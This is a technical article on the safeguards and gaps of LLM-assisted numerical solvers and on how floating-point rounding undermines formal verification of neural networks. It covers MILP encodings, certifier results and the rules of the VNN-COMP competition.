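The low error rate calls for some caution. Yang, the sole author, works for the company that develops the system and acknowledges this in the paper as a significant conflict of interest. The 1.5% figure is not an estimate of what an ordinary user would see, because the development problems make the system look better than it is and the 50 hostile inputs make it look worse. Only ten of the hostile inputs were designed to produce physically wrong results that still met the error bound. The tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed.

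Errors in the specification are the most serious limitation, because every error bound assumes that the specification is right. Given 20 requests designed to mislead it, the first agent wrote incorrect equations for four of them. Yang states in one place that the judge caught all four and in another that it catches 75% of such errors. The rate for ordinary requests is not precisely known.

### Safeguards and their gaps

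The safeguard that takes the least work is to compute the residual from the user's equations, with code that neither the network nor the agent can change, and to stop the solver only when the residual is small. This detects false fixed points and bad starting points, but not a wrong equation, a grid that is too coarse, or convergence to an unwanted solution when there are several.

A small residual does not always mean a small error. For the equation $-u''=f$ on 801 points, the condition number is about 260,000, so a relative residual of $10^{-6}$ guarantees only that the relative error is below 26%.

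If the residual does not fall quickly enough, the solver can fall back on a classical method. This protects the answer at the cost of some time. Suppose that a hybrid is 5.38 times as fast when it works, that it works on two problems in ten, and that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one. The average time with a fallback is then

$$\frac{1}{5.38}+0.8\approx0.99$$

of the classical time, so almost the whole speedup is gone. With nine successes in ten, the average is 0.29.

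The fallback also has to be a good solver by itself. If HINTS stalls on a broad wave, switching to its smoother alone guarantees convergence in theory but could take hundreds of thousands of steps, so the program should switch to multigrid or elimination instead. When the network has replaced part of the equation, the classical alternative may be a much finer grid, which requires the computation that the network was meant to avoid. The fallback also won't start if a wrong answer passes the test.

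When no method passes the checks in time, the program can decline to answer, but this can also withhold obtainable answers. Yang counts two of the judge's five rejections among the 72 tasks as fixable because the only problem was an ambiguous request. Declining also doesn't prevent errors that the checks miss. In the two failures that remained near bifurcations, the judge detected no problem and accepted the answers.

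## Classical solvers used to verify neural networks

A neural-network verifier tries to prove, before anyone uses the network, that a property holds for infinitely many inputs, whereas a residual test in a hybrid solver checks each answer after the network has contributed to it. The property is usually that the network's decision stays the same for every input within a given distance of an example. For instance, a verifier might try to prove that changing each pixel in a particular photograph of a stop sign by at most 1% cannot make the network misread the sign.

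Verifiers already work well on small networks. A standard test set contains 45 networks that advise aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision, each with five inputs and 300 units. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools answered all 186 questions about these networks within about two minutes per question. Originally, some of these questions took days to answer and some runs never finished.

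### One unit as an optimisation problem

Suppose a network takes one number $x$ as input and has one ReLU unit, which computes $z=\max(0,x)$. The network outputs "yes" if the score $0.75+0.5x-z$ is positive. At $x=0$ the score is 0.75, so the output is "yes". We minimise the score over all $x$ between $-1$ and 1 to find out whether any of them changes the output.

The ReLU unit is the only part that is not linear. A variable $t$ that must be 0 or 1 takes care of it:

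$$\min\ 0.75+0.5x-z\quad\text{subject to}\quad z\ge0,\ \ z\ge x,\ \ z\le t,\ \ z\le x+1-t,\ \ -1\le x\le1,\ \ t\in\{0,1\}.$$

If $t=1$, the constraints force $z=x$ and $x\ge0$. If $t=0$, they force $z=0$ and $x\le0$. Each case is an ordinary linear program with a minimum of 0.25. Since this is positive, no input in the range changes the decision. If $x$ could range from $-2$ to 2, the minimum would be $-0.25$, at $x=2$ and $x=-2$. Both inputs are counterexamples because they change the decision.

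A larger network needs one such variable for every ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative, and $n$ variables give up to $2^n$ cases. The verifier MIPVerify passes the whole problem to Gurobi, as Jia and Rinard (2020) explain in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. The best current tools instead calculate bounds layer by layer on a graphics processor and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

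A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves every true property. Interval arithmetic is sound but not complete. For $x$ between $-1$ and 1, it puts $0.5x$ in $[-0.5,0.5]$ and $z$ in $[0,1]$, and therefore the score in $[-0.75,1.25]$. A verifier that used only these intervals would return "unknown", although the true minimum is 0.25.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, but it is difficult for a program to be sound and still prove enough to be useful. A program that never declares anything proved is sound. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a program is complete if it searches for counterexamples in the deployed network and declares the property proved when it finds none.

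### The network in the proof and the network in use

Most verifiers prove theorems about a network that uses exact real arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds after every operation. Rounding in either the network's calculation or the verifier's own can invalidate a proof.

The first is the familiar problem of a solver that accepts small violations of its constraints. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifier set-ups on an older network designed to provoke numerical errors in a verifier's solver. Three set-ups, all of which relied on optimisation, gave false assurances. The second problem remains even if the verifier makes no errors, because its theorem is about a slightly different network.

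The rounding error also depends on the order of the additions. Take the numbers $2^{53}$, 1 and $-2^{53}$, whose sum is 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, the whole numbers just above $2^{53}$ that the machine can store are two apart, so $2^{53}+1$ rounds to $2^{53}$. Therefore

$$(2^{53}+1)-2^{53}=0,\qquad\text{but}\qquad(2^{53}-2^{53})+1=1.$$

Precision matters in the same way. Added from left to right, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

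Each unit in a network may add up thousands of products. The order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). On parallel hardware, the order can also vary from one run to the next. Because rounding makes the sum depend on this order, a single trained network can compute several slightly different functions in use.

Rounding can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the function $x/(|x|+1)$, which some networks use in place of ReLU. Its exact value never decreases as $x$ grows, but its value in 32-bit arithmetic falls from 0.9375 at $x=15$ to about 0.93749994 at $x=15.0000029$, because the machine rounds the second denominator up.

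### False assurances

Jia and Rinard were the first to exploit this gap systematically. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs, then ran them with five of the methods that the software library PyTorch offers for the main calculation. For each method, they found images for which MIPVerify had reported that no small change could alter the decision, and slightly changed versions that the network classified differently. The methods round differently, so each had its own counterexamples. The verifier's proofs for these images had succeeded by a narrow margin, so a tiny error was enough to invalidate them.

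Szász and colleagues extended the argument by distinguishing theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns every result the deployed network can produce. Outward-rounded intervals guarantee only theoretical soundness. If a verifier adds the three numbers above as $(2^{53}-2^{53})+1$, it gets the interval $[1,1]$, which contains the true sum but not 0, the result of a program that adds from left to right. A verifier that also adds from left to right gets $[0,2]$, which contains both 0 and 1.

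They tested whether this matters by running altered versions of a network for handwritten digits in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batch sizes of 1 and 10. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in every environment. The others matched that accuracy in some environments but classified only 0.11% correctly in others. For example, on a GPU with PyTorch, one version's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when the batch size changed from 1 to 10.

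They then ran eight verifiers in ten set-ups on 100 images: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN (in three set-ups), GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. A sound verifier would certify none of the images, because each network misbehaves on all of them under some precision or order of additions.

| What the network's behaviour depended on | Environments in which it misbehaved | Set-ups that gave false assurances |
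|---|---|---|
| Precision | one of the two precisions | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest for verifiers | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Every set-up failed the precision test and the hardest order test. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, since that network never misbehaved in any environment tested. Szász and colleagues reply that nobody can easily list the orders a complex system might use, so a verifier should cover all of them. They also attribute the four successes in the third row to luck, because those verifiers' methods don't guarantee success.

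They conclude that verification should target the deployed network. They do not offer a practically sound verifier, but they think one will need strong assumptions about the environment, ideally that it always adds numbers in the same known order.

These networks were built to deceive, so the results don't show how often an honest user receives a false assurance. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) provides better evidence on this. It examines a certifier that calculates in exact fractions and comes with a machine-checked proof that it is correct for real arithmetic. Murray found 30 false certificates for each of three ordinary image networks run in 32-bit arithmetic, but only for image changes of size $4\times10^{-8}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$, which are far too small to matter. At the usual distances, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search around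 the certified test images found no false certificates.

When Murray changed the networks' weights to enlarge the rounding errors, the same search refuted 24, 204 and 370 certificates on the three networks, up to 7.9% of those issued. The networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and the certifier's results barely changed. Rounding is therefore a minor concern for an ordinary 32-bit network, but a serious one for a network from an untrusted source. The concern also grows at lower precision. In 16-bit arithmetic, the false certificates for ordinary networks began at distances between 0.0004 and 0.009.

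### Bounds that include the network's rounding

The most direct remedy is to widen the verifier's bounds until they cover the network's rounding errors as well as its own. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the smallest sum that any order can produce is impractically hard in general. But classical error analysis gives a simple bound for all orders. When a program adds $n$ numbers, each of them passes through at most $n-1$ additions, and each addition has a relative error of at most $u$. The computed sum is therefore off by at most about

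$$(n-1)\,u\,\sum_i|x_i|.$$

For the three numbers above, $u=2^{-53}$ and the bound is about 4, which easily covers the error in the computed result of 0. But the bound grows with the number of terms and can be far larger than the actual error.

Murray builds a certifier on error analysis of this kind. It starts from the margin $m$, the gap between the score of the winning class and that of a rival, and a number $L$ that limits how fast the margin can change with the input. In exact arithmetic, no input within distance $\varepsilon$ can change the decision if $m>L\varepsilon$ for every rival. Murray's version requires

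$$m>L\varepsilon+E,$$

where $E$ bounds the rounding errors in the margin, both at the example and at every input within $\varepsilon$ of it. A network with large rounding errors has a large $E$, so the certifier refused every image at the usual distances on the three altered networks.

The drawback is that some correct certificates are lost. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and the certifier certified. It compares Murray's method with GPUPoly, an established verifier that also accounts for the network's rounding.

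| Test images | Murray's method, exact arithmetic | Murray's method, 32-bit | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.4 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| Clothing | 79.5 | 79.1 | 49.4 | 17.5 |
| Small photographs | 36.0 | 27.5 | 41.3 | 3.0 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.4 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 52.1 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.3 | 70.1 | 54.5 | 0.7 |

GPUPoly loses so much because it adds an allowance for rounding error at every multiplication, and these allowances build up through the layers. Even so, the comparison favours GPUPoly, because it had to cover a smaller set of changes and Murray undercounted its 32-bit rounding. The figures for Murray's method use measurements from a 64-bit run of the network. Without those measurements, the figure for small photographs falls to 17.0%.

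In 64-bit arithmetic, neither tool lost any certificates by allowing for rounding, but each number takes twice as much memory as in 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, neither tool could certify anything. This is a serious limitation, because specialised hardware is often designed for 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. Murray's theory also does not cover some operations that fast hardware merges into one step, and the certifier is ordinary Python code without a machine-checked proof.

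### Whole-number arithmetic

Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding the problem by using quantised networks, which store weights and signals as whole numbers on a fixed scale. A computer adds whole numbers exactly, so the order of addition does not affect the sum, as long as the total does not exceed the largest number the machine can store. Szász and colleagues also consider fixed-scale arithmetic a promising way to achieve practical soundness, because its rounding errors have a known limit.

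The rounding has not disappeared, but it now happens at known points and by a known rule. A verifier can include it exactly. If a layer rounds the value $a$ to the whole number $k$, the solver adds the constraints

$$a-\tfrac12\le k\le a+\tfrac12,\qquad k\ \text{a whole number},$$

plus a rule for ties. This adds a whole-number variable for every rounding step, on top of the yes-or-no variables for the ReLU units, so the problem becomes harder to solve. The solver must also be exact, or its own tolerances bring the old errors back.

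Quantising also changes the network. A coarse scale can reduce its accuracy, and a proof about the original network does not apply to the quantised one.

### Verifying the code itself

The third option is to verify the program that will actually run. Software verifiers, which check programs for bugs, can follow every rounding step in the code. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small C programs, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases, an incorrect one in 3%, and none in the rest. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

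Verifiers that assume real arithmetic work on much larger networks, but their proofs apply to an idealised version of the network, not its exact code. In the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. For now, proofs about exact code are limited to small networks.

Verifying the code also requires that it always does the same thing. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check the results of networks across different hardware, notes that some systems force every run to follow the same order, but that this slows the network down and takes considerable engineering.

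Even stating the problem precisely has been difficult. Verifiers usually receive the network as an ONNX file and the property as a VNN-LIB file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first version of VNN-LIB could not state which number type a verifier should assume. The new version requires a declared type, such as 32-bit, and defines precisely what each query means. But ONNX still has no formal definition of what a network file computes. A working group has been preparing one for part of the format since 2024 and has not announced a release date. A query can now specify the precision, but the files still don't determine the order of additions.

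### What the competition checks

The annual competition strongly discourages false claims by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for an incorrect one. But until 2026, its rules allowed a counterexample to violate the constraints by a small tolerance. In the one-unit network, let $x$ range from $-1.49999$ to $1.49999$. The smallest score is 0.000005, so no input in this range changes the decision. If the rules tolerated inputs up to 0.0001 outside the range, however, $x=1.50001$ would count as a counterexample, because its score is $-0.000005$. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both would be correct under the rules.

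Under the new rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy the constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software on an ordinary processor. If the output misses the requirement by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run also rounds, so a different machine could reverse a borderline verdict. The fixed software only ensures that everyone gets the same verdict.

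Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer in the main track that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. These eight tools' totals ranged from one such answer for α,β-CROWN, which answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions, to 955 for a new tool with a last-minute bug in its output. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers used the AI coding tool Claude Code to write almost all of it within two months.

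These counts are reassuring about ordinary networks but provide little evidence about rounding. The organisers can usually refute a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample that works in the reference run, so they would miss a network that fails only on a graphics processor. Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the many tools that assume real arithmetic. PyRAT, which came third, is an exception. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces its developers' claim that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic. In 2026 the developers limited this claim to ordinary processors, and they entered the tool on a machine with a graphics processor.

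The rules also let a verifier claim that it has proved a property without supplying anything to check, whereas anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. The organisers' long-term goal is to require a checkable proof. Checking it would expose bugs in the verifier and errors in its solver, but the proof would cover the deployed network only if the theorem accounted for that network's rounding.
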